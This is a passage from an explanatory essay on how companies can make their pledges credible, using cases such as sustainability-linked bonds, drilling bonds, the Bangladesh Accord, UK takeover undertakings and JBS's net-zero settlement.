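A company that can't safely sign an agreement with its competitors can still publish a pledge that depends on what they do. Suppose dropping the solvent would cost Harrow $30m a year if it acted alone, mostly in lost customers, but only $5m if the other four makers did the same. Harrow values the trust it would gain at $12m a year. It would lose $18m a year by acting alone but gain $7m if everyone acted, so it will refuse an unconditional pledge and might accept a conditional one. If its rivals are in the same position, conditional pledges could lead all five companies to drop the solvent, even though none would promise to do so alone.

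A conditional pledge also gives rivals a reason to join. If Harrow promised to give up the solvent regardless of what its rivals did, they could stay out and take its customers. If Harrow will keep selling the old paint unless they join, they have less to gain by staying out.

The condition can determine when the pledge starts or when it ends. Harrow could promise to drop the solvent once makers with 80% of national sales have made the same promise. This costs Harrow nothing until most of the market has committed, though the pledge may never take effect. A clause that releases Harrow when a rival goes back to the solvent is riskier. If all five pledges contained it, one company's return to the solvent would release all the others at once, faster than the unravelling in the table.

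Harrow could limit that damage by allowing itself a smaller response. For example, if makers with more than 30% of sales were using the solvent, it might delay its next reduction by a year but not reverse the earlier ones. An independent body should measure the market share, because a clause is much easier to abuse if the company itself judges whether its competitors are doing enough. That question also arises with the AI developer Anthropic's clauses about competitors.

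An unconditional pledge is more useful when the company's own conduct does the harm. If Harrow stops dumping waste in a river, the people downstream benefit even if a rival keeps polluting another river. Similarly, the hospitals that want paint without the solvent need to know what will be in Harrow's tins, so a promise that depends on four other companies is of little use to them. A conditional pledge makes more sense when rivals would cause the same harm in the company's place, such as when another bank would finance the coal mine that the first one turned down.

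## Putting money at stake

The soy traders could leave their pact without paying anything. A company can make its pledge harder to drop by agreeing in advance to lose money if it breaks it. It might agree to pay its lenders a higher interest rate in that case, or give a third party money or a guarantee before it starts work. The interest penalties that companies have agreed to so far are mostly too small to make an expensive change worthwhile. The evidence for guarantees is better, but nearly all of it comes from industries where they are legally required.

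### From issue to step-up

When a company sells a sustainability-linked bond, it borrows from investors and names a measure, a target and a deadline. If it misses the target, it pays a higher interest rate until the bond matures. It can spend the money on anything, whereas money from a green bond has to go to environmental projects.

*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a seven-year bond that the Italian power company Enel sold in October 2020. Enel paid 1% interest and promised that renewables would make up 60% of its generating capacity by 2022. If it had fallen short, it would have paid 1.25% until 2027. It reached 63%, so the rate stayed at 1%.

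That step-up of 25 basis points was the median among the bonds that Berrada and colleagues found from the market's first years, up to February 2022. On average, those bonds ran for 7.6 years and the step-up could not begin until 4.6 years in, so a company that missed its target would pay the higher rate for only about three years.

Suppose Harrow sells a ten-year, $1bn bond tied to its promise to emit no more than 150,000 tonnes in 2030. If it misses the target, it pays an extra 25 basis points of interest for the last five years. That is $2.5m a year, or $12.5m in all. New boilers would probably bring Harrow under the limit, but they would cost $40m more than they saved in fuel, so it would be cheaper for Harrow to miss the target and pay the extra interest.

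Even boilers with a net cost of $10m might not be worth buying. If Harrow has a 20% chance of meeting the limit without them and an 80% chance with them, they reduce the expected penalty by $7.5m, or 60% of $12.5m. Berrada and colleagues derive the same condition in their model, where a company makes the effort only if the expected saving on the penalty, in today's money, exceeds the cost. To justify the $40m boilers, the penalty would have to be more than about $67m. That would require a step-up of about 1.33 percentage points, more than five times the usual size.

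### Two power companies that missed

Enel had also promised to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2023. According to its *Green Bond Report 2023* (2024), it cut the figure from 229 grams to 160 in a single year but still missed the target. The miss raised the interest rate on ten bonds worth about $11bn by 25 basis points and cost Enel roughly €83m in total (Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*), the largest penalty the market had seen.

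Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. To save gas, the Italian government had coal plants run as much as possible until September 2023. Spain delayed closing a coal plant that Enel's subsidiary had asked to shut in 2021. Enel maintains that its figure would otherwise have been well below 148 grams. This is plausible, since Enel reported 101 grams for 2024, against a target of 140.

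Enel could perhaps have avoided paying the extra interest. Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* reports that a clause in the bonds let the company change its baseline after an event outside its control, and a war that upended energy policy would probably have qualified. Enel said beforehand that it would not use the clause, although paying would cost it about $27m a year. It had a good commercial reason to pay, because all the senior unsecured debt it had issued since 2019 was sustainability-linked and it needed the trust of the investors who would have lost the extra interest. Studies of fraud and pollution suggest that companies lose the most business when they wrong their own trading partners, which in this case were those investors.

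A year earlier, Greece's Public Power Corporation had missed its target of cutting direct emissions by 40% between 2019 and 2022. It cut them by 36%, because it burned more lignite, a dirty form of coal, during the crisis. Public Power Corporation's *Performance Report for the Sustainability-Linked Senior Notes due in 2026* (2023) put the cost of the 50-basis-point step-up at about €4m a year on a €775m bond. Investors seemed untroubled. In S&P Global's *Higher costs loom for sustainability-linked bond issuers as deadlines approach* (2023), an analyst at the rating agency Fitch said that sustainability funds had not sold much of the bond, and that they would have been more likely to sell if the company's own performance had caused the miss.

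Both companies had to disclose the result, unlike the 320 firms whose 2020 emissions targets disappeared. Public Power Corporation issued a one-page announcement with the target, the result and the cost. Enel's disclosure was full and clear but easy to overlook inside a 500-page report, as GlobalCapital complained in *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB*.

### What a triggered penalty shows

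Josephine Richardson, head of research at the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, told Bloomberg that Enel's miss was good for the market because it showed that targets could be ambitious. An investor quoted by IPE, a magazine for pension funds, worried that such events could weaken companies' motivation to improve.

Richardson is right that the contracts worked as contracts, since the companies reported missing their targets and paid their lenders. But both companies still missed the emissions cuts they had pledged. The step-ups could hardly have prevented this once governments wanted the coal plants running, so the two cases are weak evidence of whether 25 or 50 basis points would change the decision of a company that was free to choose. They are better evidence that a company will pay a modest penalty to lenders it expects to borrow from again.

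The lenders may even prefer that the company miss its target. On the day Enel told investors about the higher interest, one of the affected bonds outperformed a similar Enel bond without the penalty. Public Power Corporation's second bond, due in 2028, required a 57% cut in emissions by 2023. Richardson expected that bond to do worse than the first if the company met the target (BNN Bloomberg's *Greece's PPC may be back on track for ESG bond target*). The company cut emissions by 57.81%, so its *Performance Report for the Sustainability-Linked Senior Notes due in 2028* (2024) announced that there would be no step-up. Some lenders care about emissions for their own sake, but the contract gives them no financial reason to help the company meet its target.

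Both companies have since turned to other kinds of debt. In September 2025 Enel sold $4.5bn of ordinary bonds and said it no longer needed debt tied to sustainability targets, because such debt had achieved its purpose. Its older bonds still carry penalties for missing targets in 2030 and 2040, but each penalty ends when its bond matures. Public Power Corporation repaid its 2026 bond early with money from a green bond, according to Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised it. Other issuers are expected to choose more "realistic" targets after a string of misses (IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough*). Issuers would then incur fewer penalties without necessarily reducing emissions.

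### Whether issuers cut emissions faster

Berrada and colleagues compared about 100 companies that had issued sustainability-linked bonds with companies that had not. After issuing the bonds, the issuers cut their carbon intensity (emissions divided by revenue) about seven percentage points a year faster than the other companies. This difference is large because the average cut was only about 6% a year. Berrada and colleagues conclude that the penalty is big enough to motivate the average issuer.

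That conclusion is doubtful because the companies chose to issue the bonds. A power company that has already decided to close its coal plants can promise lower emissions at little risk, and it may hope for cheaper borrowing or good publicity. Its emissions intensity would then fall after the bond sale even if the step-up had no effect. Berrada and colleagues found that issuers were not already improving faster before they issued, but managers could still have had plans that they had not yet carried out. Bauer and colleagues thought that climate pledges reveal such private plans, and the small size of the usual step-up makes the same explanation likely here.

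A power company's emissions intensity can also fall just because higher electricity prices raised its revenue. Berrada and colleagues found no clear effect on issuers' absolute emissions.

They also found that 36% of the 146 bonds with enough data were overpriced, meaning that investors paid more than the bond would be worth if the company were certain to miss its target and pay the step-up. A company that can sell such a bond gains from cheap borrowing even if it expects to miss, so its willingness to issue one is weak evidence that it intends to meet its target. The measure is rough, since another 53% of the bonds sold for less than they would have been worth with no step-up at all, leaving only about a tenth in the range that makes sense. But the bonds that looked most overpriced did tend to fall in value over the following 20 days.

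If investors valued a stronger commitment, they should accept lower interest from a company that agreed to a larger penalty. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq) tests this on bonds issued between 2019 and 2025. The median step-up was 10 basis points among the 561 bonds in its main sample at issue, lower than in the earlier study partly because bonds with no step-up were counted as zero. Companies whose bonds included a step-up borrowed about 49 basis points more cheaply than those without one, but the size of the step-up made no significant difference.

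A discount of 49 basis points is larger than most step-ups. If the clause caused all of it, a company could miss its target, pay the penalty and still save money overall. Some of the discount probably reflects safer borrowers, since the comparison adjusted for currency, sector and year but not for credit rating. Either way, a company gets no reward from the market for raising its penalty from 10 basis points to 100, so a drafter who wants a larger penalty must find another reason for the company to accept it.

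Investors also reacted little to bad news. Long and colleagues found no significant change in borrowing costs when companies reported being behind on their targets. When a report was overdue, borrowing costs rose by about 17 basis points in one test, but another test of missing reports found no effect.

### Loans and executive pay

Banks make sustainability-linked loans on the same principle. *Sustainable finance put to the data test* (De Novellis, 2026) summarises a study by De Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella of 3,859 large loans made between 2018 and 2022. On average, borrowers with sustainability-linked loans did not reduce their emissions more than similar companies over the next three years. Borrowers with green loans, which restrict how the money is spent, reduced their emissions more than similar companies did.

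Only 22.5% of the sustainability-linked loans had environmental targets that were transparent and measurable. Borrowers with these loans improved their environmental ratings by up to eight points out of 100 after three years. According to the study, such loans work only when the targets are clear, verifiable and relevant to the company's main impacts. That fits what happened with vague climate pledges. But a better rating is weaker evidence than a fall in emissions, because raters may reward a company for publishing good data, and a company that agrees to a measurable target probably has good data already.

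A company can also tie its executives' pay to a target, which puts their own money at stake. Enel did this with the same measure it used in its bonds, emissions per kilowatt-hour in 2023 (Enel's *2022 Communication on Progress*). In principle, this gives a chief executive who will leave in two years and cares little about later losses a reason to keep the pledge. But executives seldom miss the environmental and social targets in their pay plans, more plausibly because boards set targets that managers already expect to meet than because the bonuses work very well. The board can also change the plan the following year, so tying pay to a pledge adds little unless an outsider sets the target or has to approve changes to it.

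### Guarantees that the law demands

A step-up takes effect after a company misses its target and depends on the company's ability to pay. With financial assurance, an outsider holds money or a guarantee from the start and uses it if the company breaks its promise. Companies rarely offer this voluntarily. *Modernizing Bonding Requirements for Natural Gas Producers* (2023) notes that since the 1920s, American law has required natural gas producers to post a bond before drilling. The law has similar requirements for coal mines and nuclear plants.

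A coal company has to pay to restore the land after mining it, when the mine no longer earns money. A 1977 federal law therefore requires a financial guarantee before mining starts. The company can deposit cash or pay an insurer to promise the money. But the law also let states accept a "self-bond" from a company with strong finances, which was little more than the company's own promise to pay.

Self-bonds saved the companies insurance fees and looked safe while coal was profitable. Then Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016, leaving the states with promises from companies that could not pay their debts. Wyoming had $411m of self-bonds from Alpha and settled for a $61m priority claim in the bankruptcy. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy, so the public escaped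 the worst outcome, but the self-bonds had offered little protection. A regulator could have refused self-bonds years earlier, when the companies could still afford better guarantees.

### What a bond requirement did in Texas

An oil driller with few assets has little to fear from a large clean-up bill, because it can go bankrupt and leave others to pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas required all oil and gas producers to obtain a bond or similar cover. Insurers based their prices on each producer's finances and safety record, so the riskiest producers paid the most (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

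The rule took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when its yearly licence came up for renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, and producers couldn't change them. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that were alike except for when they had to comply.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the rule raised the share of producers that left the industry in a year from about 10% to about 16%. Small producers accounted for most of the increase. Among the smallest fifth, the share rose from 17% the year before the rule to 28% in its first year, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7%. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing producers fell from about 16 a month to about three, and violations of environmental rules fell by about 23%.

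Larger companies with better records took over most of the small producers' output, so the state lost little production. The result was similar when North Dakota raised its bonds. *Effects of Stricter Environmental Regulations on Resource Development* compared North Dakota with neighbouring Montana and found no measurable effect on total drilling, though smaller operators cut production and left.

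This is the best evidence that money held by an outsider changes what companies do, but it applies only partly to voluntary pledges. Part of the improvement in Texas came from driving out the worst producers, who had to buy a bond or stop drilling. If the bond had been voluntary, they would have declined it and kept drilling. A voluntary deposit can't remove such companies from the market, though it can show which companies are confident of keeping their word.

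Even compulsory bonds are often too small. The campaign group Public Citizen found that large oil and gas companies that went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020 had bought $281m of bonds, while estimating their own clean-up costs at $1.6bn (*Fueling Failure*). In Texas the required amount depends on how many wells a company has (Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*), which is easy to count but is a poor guide to what each well will cost to plug.

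Companies can also sell the obligation along with the asset. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells tended to go to low-value companies. The transferred wells went on producing about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them.

### Setting the terms of a forfeit

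Harrow could back its 2030 emissions limit with a deposit instead of a step-up. It should base the amount on the cost of keeping the promise, not on what other companies have deposited. For the $40m boilers, the forfeit had to exceed about $67m, so Harrow might deposit $70m. If it borrows at 7% and the deposit earns 4%, the deposit costs Harrow $2.1m a year. A bank guarantee would tie up less cash, and the bank's fee would show how likely the bank thought Harrow was to fail.

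What triggers the penalty matters as much as its size. Enel would have paid the same extra interest at 149 grams as at 200, so a company in its position saves nothing by reducing its emissions once it is certain to miss the target. Harrow could instead forfeit $1.4m for every 1,000 tonnes above its limit, and lose the whole deposit if its emissions were still at 200,000 tonnes. This gives Harrow a reason to cut emissions only if the penalty per tonne is higher than the cost of cutting a tonne. If the boilers save 50,000 tonnes, they cost $0.8m per 1,000 tonnes, so Harrow would buy them rather than pay the penalty.

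The forfeit should also be due if Harrow publishes no result. A2A, another Italian energy company, missed a target on a bond whose interest rate was to rise from the first interest period after the company published its report. The auditor's statement was dated 31 March 2025, two weeks after the yearly interest date of 16 March, which appears to have delayed the increase by almost a year (Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up*). A fixed calendar date for the penalty would have prevented this delay.

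Harrow's lenders should not receive the money, because they would profit from a miss. They might also agree to waive the penalty. Nicholas Pfaff of the International Capital Market Association told S&P Global that when a war causes a miss, it is "perfectly normal" for the two sides to discuss renegotiating. Berrada and colleagues suggest paying some or all of the penalty to a charity. The charity, like any recipient, would then have a reason to allege a miss, so an independent auditor should decide whether one has occurred. A trustee with fixed instructions should hold the deposit and have no power to return it early.

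Finally, the money has to be available even if Harrow goes bankrupt. A step-up is a debt that a bankrupt company may not pay, and a bankrupt company may not fulfil a legal duty either. American courts have held that the duty to plug oil and gas wells survives bankruptcy, yet bankrupt companies still abandon wells (DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms Are Leaving a Multi-billion Dollar Cleanup Bill to the Public*). Harrow's deposit should therefore be in an account that its other creditors cannot claim. If Harrow sells a factory before 2030, the trustee should keep that factory's share of the deposit until the buyer has accepted the same limit and put up its own money.

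## Giving outsiders a legal right to enforce

A deposit works without a lawsuit, but few companies would hand over $70m voluntarily. Giving someone the right to sue the company is cheaper, but most pledges don't do this. If Harrow announces on its website that it will drop the solvent and then keeps using it, a hospital that read the announcement usually can't sue for breach of contract, because it has no agreement with Harrow. Harrow could change this by signing a contract with the people its pledge protects, or by registering the pledge with a body that can enforce it. Even if it does neither, a regulator may be able to treat the broken pledge as a deception.

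### The Bangladesh accord and its rival

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Clothing brands' own inspection programmes had failed to prevent it. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands and retailers from over 20 countries joined, and the accord covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), a law firm that later represented the unions.

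Independent engineers inspected the factories. Each brand then had to make its suppliers complete the repairs by set deadlines, and had to agree to prices or other terms that let the suppliers afford the work. Because the unions were parties to the contract, they could bring a complaint against a brand. A committee with equal numbers from both sides heard the complaint first, and either side could then take it to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitration decision.

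Gap, Walmart and other North American companies would not accept that legal exposure, and in July 2013 they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories, published the results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But the companies ran it and the unions were not parties to it, so workers' representatives could not take a brand to arbitration.

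The Alliance reported that 93% of the required repairs were complete when it closed at the end of 2018. The accord's figure was about 85% when its first term ended that May. This gap doesn't show that the Alliance worked better, because it had several months longer and less than half as many factories, and some factories supplied members of both programmes. There is also no sign that the unions' legal rights made repairs faster. The threat of losing buyers, which both programmes could make, probably moved factory owners most, while the right to arbitration put pressure on the brands.

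The unions used that right against two brands in 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the main issues were whether the brands had held suppliers to the deadlines and had negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled the next month, agreeing to pay $2m towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports workers (Textile World's *Global Unions Reach $2.3 Million Bangladesh Accord Settlement With Multinational Brand* (2018)). The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, and IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reported that the brands had met all the terms.

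The $2m is less than $13,400 per factory, a modest sum for a multinational brand. The brands' names stayed confidential, so customers could not punish them. Because both cases ended in settlements, the tribunal never ruled on how much a brand must contribute to make repairs affordable. The unions also relied on lawyers who worked for free. Even so, the brands paid to repair factories they did not own, and the Alliance gave workers' representatives no comparable way to make a brand pay.

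The accord has also lasted longer. The International Accord replaced it in August 2021, and in November 2023 the parties renewed that agreement for three years, with an automatic renewal for another three (International Accord (2023)). A similar agreement covers Pakistan. According to IndustriALL, more than 100 brands had signed again when its renewed version took effect in January 2026, but four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, had said they would not. By September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories, the most so far, and covered over 2,000 factories with more than 3.4 million workers (International Accord (2026)). Brands can still leave lawfully by not signing the next agreement, so the unions have to win their consent again every few years.

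### Patent promises

Sometimes a company can enforce a promise that it was not a party to. Standards bodies, which agree on technical designs such as Wi-Fi, ask companies with essential patents to promise licences on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Without this promise, a patent owner could wait until every manufacturer depended on the standard and then demand very high royalties. Motorola had made such promises to two standards bodies, but it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products such as the Xbox. Microsoft sued as a beneficiary of the promises. Microsoft estimated that Motorola was demanding more than $4bn a year. In 2013 a federal judge set the royalty at about $1.8m a year. A jury then awarded Microsoft $14.5m for breach of contract, and an appeals court upheld the outcome in 2015. Courts can therefore enforce even a loosely worded promise when they can use market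 prices to decide what is reasonable. But Microsoft had the money and the motive to sue, which people living near a polluting factory seldom have. Stricter terms can also discourage companies from making the promise. After the standards body IEEE tightened its patent policy in 2015, several large patent owners refused to make the new promise, and IEEE later relaxed the policy.

### Kraft and the Cadbury factory

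In September 2009 the American food company Kraft announced a possible bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury. Kraft said it believed it could keep open Cadbury's Somerdale factory, near Bristol, which Cadbury had decided in 2007 to close. Kraft won control of Cadbury in February 2010 and announced about a week later that Somerdale would close, with the loss of around 400 jobs.

The Takeover Panel, which polices bids for British companies, publicly criticized Kraft. It accepted that Kraft had an "honest and genuine belief" that it could keep the factory running, but found that its statements "were not prepared to the standards required" (*Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover*). Just Food reported that, in the Panel's view, Kraft should not have made the statements without knowing the details of Cadbury's closure plans.

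Kraft faced no fine. Its general counsel said the company "never made a promise or a commitment" to keep the factory open, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010). The clearest consequence was that a banker who had advised Kraft, and was in line to become the Panel's next director general, withdrew his candidacy. The UK Government said it would monitor Kraft's other commitments, but admitted it had limited power to enforce them.

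The Panel then added a rule that treated a bidder's stated intention as a commitment for 12 months, unless there was a "material change of circumstances". This bound bidders that had only meant to describe their plans, and gave a broad excuse to any bidder that wanted to escape. In 2014 the American drug company Pfizer offered commitments on investment and jobs that would last at least five years during its failed bid for AstraZeneca, which prompted the Panel to reconsider (Out-Law (2014)).

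The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) sets out two kinds of statement, and since January 2015 a bidder has had to choose between them.

| | Statement of intention | Post-offer undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| What the bidder must do | Describe its plans honestly and on reasonable grounds | Do what it promised, by the date or for the period stated |
| If it changes its mind within the period | Consult the Panel, then announce the change and the reasons | Comply anyway, unless the Panel agrees that a condition in the undertaking applies |
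| Monitoring under the 2015 rules | No regular reports | Reports signed by a director; the Panel can also require an independent supervisor, whom the bidder pays |

The rules strictly limit the conditions a bidder can attach to an undertaking. A bidder can't excuse itself by citing a material change of circumstances, its directors' duties or unspecified disasters. It can include a condition that releases it if the Panel finds that an event it neither controlled nor caused has made compliance impossible, rather than just harder. Several respondents wanted looser conditions, and one asked whether "all reasonable efforts" would be enough. The Panel rejected that standard because giving an undertaking is voluntary.

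A bidder also needs the Panel's consent before it relies on a condition. The Panel can ask a court to order compliance. It explained that this power works best before a breach, because a court may struggle to undo what a company has already done. A judge could more easily have stopped Kraft from closing Somerdale than made it reopen the factory with a new workforce.

### SoftBank's promise to Arm

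SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was the first bidder to give an undertaking, when it bought the British chip designer Arm for £24bn in 2016. It promised to at least double Arm's UK workforce within five years, from 1,749 to 3,498. It also promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge, employ more people abroad and keep the proportion of technical staff broadly in line with the past. The last promise made it harder to meet the jobs target by hiring cheaper non-technical staff.

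The undertakings were unconditional, and the accountancy firm Grant Thornton supervised compliance (Conventus Law, 2016). SoftBank's first yearly report showed 2,173 UK employees (IT Pro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out*). By 2021 there were more than 3,500, so SoftBank narrowly met the target (UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank's 2016 pledge*, 2022).

The undertaking expired in 2021. The next year Arm cut about 700 UK jobs, a fifth of its British workforce and about 40% of the jobs it had added. It cut about 550 jobs elsewhere, roughly 16% of its staff there, based on the totals in Computing's *Layoffs at chip designer Arm hit UK hardest*.

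This timing suggests that the undertaking may have protected some jobs while it lasted. But a planned sale of Arm to the American chip company Nvidia collapsed in February 2022, and SoftBank's investment business had made heavy losses, so Arm might have cut those jobs in 2022 anyway. SoftBank also hoped to expand Arm when it bought the company, so it is unclear how much of the hiring it would have done without the promise. The case is good evidence that a precise, supervised promise can be kept until it expires. Anyone who wanted the jobs to last should have asked SoftBank to keep the number above 3,498 for several more years.

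### How American regulators enforce privacy promises

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. Its consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies instead on a law that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A published privacy policy is a claim about a company's service, so if the company breaks the policy, the FTC can argue that it misled customers about something that mattered to them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

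The online toy shop Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' personal information. When it failed in 2000, its customer list was one of the few valuable things it had left, and it tried to sell the list to help pay its creditors. The FTC sued, and many states objected to the sale. A Disney subsidiary, which owned most of Toysmart, paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Toysmart's promise was kept even though breaking it would have been more profitable and the company no longer had a reputation to protect.

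The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids further deception and may require outside assessments. A company that breaks the order faces fines. Facebook agreed to such an order, which became final in 2012, after the FTC accused it of sharing information it had told users they could keep private. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5bn for violating the order.

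Deception law works best against false statements about what a company is doing now, such as a claim that it does not sell data when it does. A promise about 2040 is harder to call false in 2026, because the company may mean it sincerely and change its mind later. The law usually punishes a company for misleading people and does not require it to carry out its plans.

### JBS and net zero by 2040

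In 2021 JBS, a Brazilian company and the world's largest meat producer, pledged to reach net zero emissions by 2040, including those of the farms that supply it. Its slogan was "anything less is not an option" (Eschenbacher, Magalhaes and Jessop, *Exclusive-Brazilian meatpacker JBS says net-zero emissions pledge was 'never a promise'*, 2025). In June 2023 an advertising industry review board recommended that its American subsidiary stop making certain net zero claims (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Recommends JBS Discontinue 'Net Zero' Emissions by 2040*, 2023).

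New York's attorney general sued the subsidiary in February 2024 under the state's consumer protection laws. She argued that JBS had no viable plan to reach net zero and was planning to increase demand for its meat. In January 2025 a judge dismissed the complaint but let her amend it. By then JBS had changed its wording from a "commitment to achieve" net zero to an "ambition to achieve" it, and the judge wanted a clearer account of how the new wording broke the law (The Climate Litigation Database's *People v. JBS USA Food Co*). He did accept that promising results without a plan can be grounds for a fraud claim (Mon and Rogers (2025), *NY Court Stalls JBS Greenwashing Suit*). The millions JBS had spent on preparatory work and the $1bn sustainability-linked bond it had issued also helped its case (Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*).

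The two sides settled on 31 October 2025, and JBS admitted no wrongdoing. Its American subsidiary agreed to pay $1.1m, most of it intended for a Cornell University programme on soil and farming. It also agreed to call net zero by 2040 a "goal" instead of a "pledge", to explain what it was doing whenever it told consumers that it was "taking real action", and to review its net zero statements every year for three years. The settlement made the advertising more accurate, but it did not require JBS to cut any emissions.

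In July 2026 JBS dropped the target. It now aims to cut emissions from its own sites and purchased energy by 30% by 2030 and 70% by 2050, compared with 2019. ESG Dive reports that those emissions are barely 3% of JBS's footprint, so meeting the 2050 target in full would remove only about 2% of the total. JBS had also promised to end illegal deforestation by its Brazilian cattle suppliers by the end of 2025, but the report that dropped the emissions target did not mention this promise (SEJ's *World's Largest Meat Company Abandons Climate and Deforestation Goals* (2026)).

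Two weeks after the report came out, Greenpeace Netherlands asked a Dutch court to make JBS disclose information about its emissions, supply chain and expansion plans, for use in a possible lawsuit (Arnold & Porter's *Escalating Its Legal Strategy, Greenpeace Netherlands Petitions Dutch Court for Information* (2026)).

### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

JBS is a strong example for critics of enforceable pledges. It softened its wording, which helped it in court. The settlement then required even softer wording, and eight months later JBS had dropped the target. Its sustainability chief, Jason Weller, told the Financial Times that the company was now setting goals where it had "operational control" (Mongabay's *Meat giant JBS silently ditches bolder environmental targets in latest review*, 2026). He also said that regulators, among others, had come to expect measurable goals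 (Leatherbiz's *JBS reworks its climate goals to focus on its own operations*).

But the lawsuit is only one possible cause. Weller's main explanation was that JBS could not measure or control emissions across hundreds of thousands of independent farms, which was also true in 2021. Other livestock companies and grain traders were scaling back their climate plans at about the same time, as were Shell, HSBC and many other companies with no comparable settlement. This suggests that JBS might have dropped the target even if New York had never sued.

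British takeovers, where bidders can choose whether to be bound, offer clearer evidence. By June 2019 only three bidders had given undertakings, possibly because the rules are so demanding (Financier Worldwide's *The emergence of post-offer undertakings under the Takeover Code* (2019)). All three bids were worth more than £5bn and politically sensitive, and there had been only about ten bids that large since the rules began. Most companies evidently avoid a binding promise unless they need one to win approval or support. Gap and Walmart similarly stayed out of the Bangladesh accord.

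Some companies keep quiet about targets they already have. The climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that about a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them. They may fear being sued, but they may also want to avoid political attacks or criticism from campaigners. These companies may still be working towards their targets.

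Making a pledge legally enforceable can increase the number of companies that keep it, even if fewer sign. Suppose ten paint makers would sign a pledge with no legal force to stop using a solvent, but only two would keep their word once it became expensive. If the pledge were enforceable, perhaps only four would sign, but all four would keep it, so two more companies would stop using the solvent. If only one company signed the enforceable version, however, one fewer would stop. The Bangladesh accord grew from about 200 brands to 300, although its members knew that unions had taken two of them to arbitration. It helped that the brands shared the cost of inspections and all faced pressure from unions and campaigners to join.

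Vaguer wording makes a pledge harder to check. Campaigners and investors could measure JBS against its old target, which covered its suppliers, but under the new one they have nothing to measure for about 97% of its emissions. Still, a customer who paid more for JBS's beef because of the old pledge was better off learning that JBS had no workable plan to meet it.

The Takeover Code deals with this problem by making bidders label their statements. A bidder can describe its plans without being sued for every change, but it can't present a plan as a binding commitment. City lawyers responding to the Takeover Panel (2014) predicted that bidders would say more about their plans once honest statements of intention stopped being binding. Anyone comparing two bidders can also see which one was willing to be bound. A company making a pledge outside a takeover could do the same by stating in the first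 line whether anyone can enforce it, and who.

Labels don't help when a company makes no statement, but legislators can require one. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy, which gives regulators a statement to hold them to. Its frontier AI law takes a similar approach to developers' safety frameworks. A company can still write a weak policy under such a law, but the public will be able to read it.

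## Moving control beyond managers and shareholders

When SoftBank's undertaking to Arm expired, SoftBank still owned the company and was free to cut jobs. Founders who want a promise to outlast a five-year contract can change who controls the company by writing a purpose into its charter, reserving some decisions for an independent board, or giving the controlling shares to a foundation. How well each device works depends on who can enforce it and who can undo it, and sometimes the same people can do both.

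### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) states a public purpose in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its board must balance that purpose with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. At least every two years, the company must tell its stockholders what objectives it set, how it measures progress and how well it did. It doesn't have to publish this statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

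Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over a failure to balance these interests. At a listed company, shares worth $2m are enough if that is less than 2%. If Harrow were a listed PBC worth $1bn, investors with 0.2% of it could sue. A family living beside its factory could not sue, because directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help. So if Harrow's board neglected the purpose to raise profits, only shareholders could take it to court, and they would have gained from the higher profits.

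Those stockholders would also have a weak case. Directors meet their legal duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Failing to balance competing interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A drafter can use the charter exception to make the duty stricter, and can also require yearly public statements and outside certification.

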